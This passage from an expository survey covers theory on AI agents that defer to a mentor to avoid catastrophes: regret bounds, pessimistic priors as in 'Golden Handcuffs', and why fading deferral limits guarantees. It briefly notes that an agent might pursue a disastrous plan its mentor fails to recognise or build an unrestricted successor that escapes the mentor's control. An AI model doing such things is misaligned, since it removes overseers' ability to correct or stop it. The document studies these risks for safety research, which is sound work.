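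To see why, suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 25,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 50,000 in the middle, which local generalization with a constant of 1 allows. The safe action varies unpredictably between sections, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose in another. An agent that faces a million random inputs and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 24,000 sections. It makes about 480,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 100,000, and its chance of surviving them all is less than 1 per cent.

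This construction needs mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm weights each policy in the class by how well it has matched the mentor's answers, then picks one at random according to these weights. It takes the action that policy chooses only if the mentor has already answered with the same action on a similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

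For inputs described by $n$ numbers, the regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions for $n=1$, and a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions for $n=10$. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as $n$ grows.

An agent that ends itself is penalized here even though it and the mentor face the same inputs, because a single payoff of 0 makes the agent's whole product 0. If it stops in the first round, it has a regret of 1 against a mentor that always survives. But the score measures only survival, so an agent that survives and achieves nothing still gets a perfect score.

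### Irreversible dynamics

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that gets only one run can also collect high reward when some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, in Markov decision processes that may have infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting state, so if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret over $T$ steps is $T-1$. The agent that ends itself therefore doesn't satisfy their guarantee.

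The proof reuses the result about catastrophes. It splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. A wrong action can send the agent into a worse state for the rest of the run, but that reduces the total reward by at most $T$ units. So if the total probability of being diverted is at most $p$, the loss from worse states is at most $pT$, which is 10,000 units when $p=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$. The earlier algorithm makes $p$ go to zero as $T$ grows, so the regret per step goes to zero too.

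Again leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

For $n=1$ and a million steps, this is about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the steps. For $n=10$ it is about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues call the rates "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. The rates are this high partly because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores its own rewards.

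The algorithm relies on earlier answers, so it always asks on the first step, when it has none, and it depends heavily on judging correctly which states are similar. The theorem assumes that the agent can compute the distances between states perfectly, that it observes the full state, and that it knows the class of policies to which the mentor's belongs. The mentor may be far from optimal, but then the theorem guarantees no more than the mentor's reward, whereas Kosoy's agent has to approach the optimum.

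### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returned to all computable environments with a simpler form of pessimism. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards, it can gain little by trying something new but believes it could lose a great deal.

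The agent is Bayes-optimal with two exceptions. If the best value it expects falls to −1 or below, it lets a mentor choose the next action. It also hands control to the mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly get longer as $t$ grows. With $\gamma=0.9$, these random stretches last about 23 steps around step 1,000,000 and take up nearly a fifth of the agent's time. Around step 1,000,000,000, they take up about 3 per cent.

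Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent has "sublinear regret" against the best of its mentors. They square the amount by which the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's at each step, and show that the expected sum of these squares over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. They measure each shortfall from the agent's own history, so the agent that stops at once has a shortfall of 1 on the first step and none afterwards, and its sum never exceeds 1. Despite its name, this kind of regret does not count the reward lost through a fatal first step.

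The bound also takes a long time to become informative. With $L=1{,}000$, a single mentor and a prior weight of one in a thousand for the true environment, the bound is smaller than $T$ only after about $4\times10^{22}$ steps. Before that, it permits the largest possible shortfall at every step.

The safety theorem, like Cohen and Hutter's, does apply from the first step. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$. If

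$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. This holds with certainty, and it does not depend on how complex the environment is. When an event happens for the first time, past experience cannot rule out that it brings $-L$ forever. If the prior gives that possibility a probability of $p$, the agent's value after the event is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $p$ at one in a thousand and $L=1{,}999$, this is −1, which is low enough to make the agent choose another action or hand over.

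Being on its first step is a simple event, so with a large enough $L$ the agent always lets a mentor take that step. An agent that stops on that step on its own initiative therefore violates the theorem.

Each additional bit needed to describe a danger doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires, and the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to $L$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $L=1{,}000$ and a prior weight of one in a thousand, that bound is about 69,000 steps over the agent's whole life. A danger that takes 20 more bits to describe would raise the bound about a millionfold.

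No computer can run this agent exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines whether a learned approximation would hand over at the same moments. It would if the ideal value is further from the threshold than $(L+1)b$ plus any planning error, where $b$ bounds the error in the predicted probabilities of whole sequences of events. With $L=1{,}999$, an ideal value of 0.5 and a threshold of −1, $b$ must be below 0.00075 even if planning is perfect. A more cautious agent therefore needs a more accurate predictor. The bound also has to cover every policy the agent might consider, including those for which it has hardly any data, which may make it too loose to be useful.

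### Why fading deferral limits the guarantee

The guarantees fall into a pattern. Where the class contains all computable environments, only the safety theorems count from the first step.

| Work | Reward guarantee | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | From the first step, against the optimal policy | Follows from the regret bound |
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | From the agent's own history | None |
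| Cohen and Hutter | From the agent's own history | From the first step, with high probability |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | None | From the first step, if the mentor's policy is learnable |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | From the first step, against the mentor | Follows from the regret bound |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | From the agent's own history | From the first step, for simple events |

An argument that is not from these papers suggests that this is not a coincidence. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 1 until some late step $n$, when one of them becomes fatal for that step only. The mentor always takes the first action, except at step $n$, when it takes whichever one is safe. The agent cannot tell before step $n$ which action that will be. If its probability of deferring is almost zero by then, it has to guess, and in one version of the environment it dies with a probability of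 nearly 1/2. The mentor keeps receiving 1 per step, so the agent's regret grows by almost 1/2 per step.

Therefore, no agent whose deferral fades to zero can have sublinear regret from the first step against every computable mentor in every computable environment. An agent that always defers has sublinear regret, but it never becomes independent. Kosoy's result and those of Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how complicated the environment or the mentor can be. The safety theorems avoid it because, for any fixed degree of pessimism, they do not cover events as complex as "the wrong action at step $n$" when $n$ is a long, patternless number.

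### What the mentor has to be able to do

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. If the mentor stops on the first step, an agent that does the same matches it. An unambitious mentor causes a milder problem. If it always waits, earning a reward of 0.9 per step, an agent that also waits does as well as its mentor, even if pressing the button would have brought treasure. Because the agent doesn't have to try the button, the theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated doesn't apply to it.

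Pessimism can make the mentor's limits harder to exceed. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent will avoid it as unprecedented, because no mentor will ever bring it about. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

A mentor may also fail to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to stumble upon. They might not notice if an agent began to carry it out. This is a good reason to ask a mentor what it would do instead of asking it to veto the agent's plans. But if the mentor can recognise every risky action, Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

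Asking the mentor to act does not fully solve the problem, because the mentor may not know how to recover from the situation the agent has created. For example, a careful driver who never enters an icy bend at speed may not know how to get out of one. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as a limit of their result. They also list the possibility that the agent builds a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

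An agent may have no mentor to ask because, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*, capable mentors can be too expensive or impractical at scale. They study an agent that can abstain instead. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing to a policy learned earlier gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret by abstaining when an input looks unfamiliar. But if every input is equally far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where committing would earn a positive reward, and sublinear regret is impossible.
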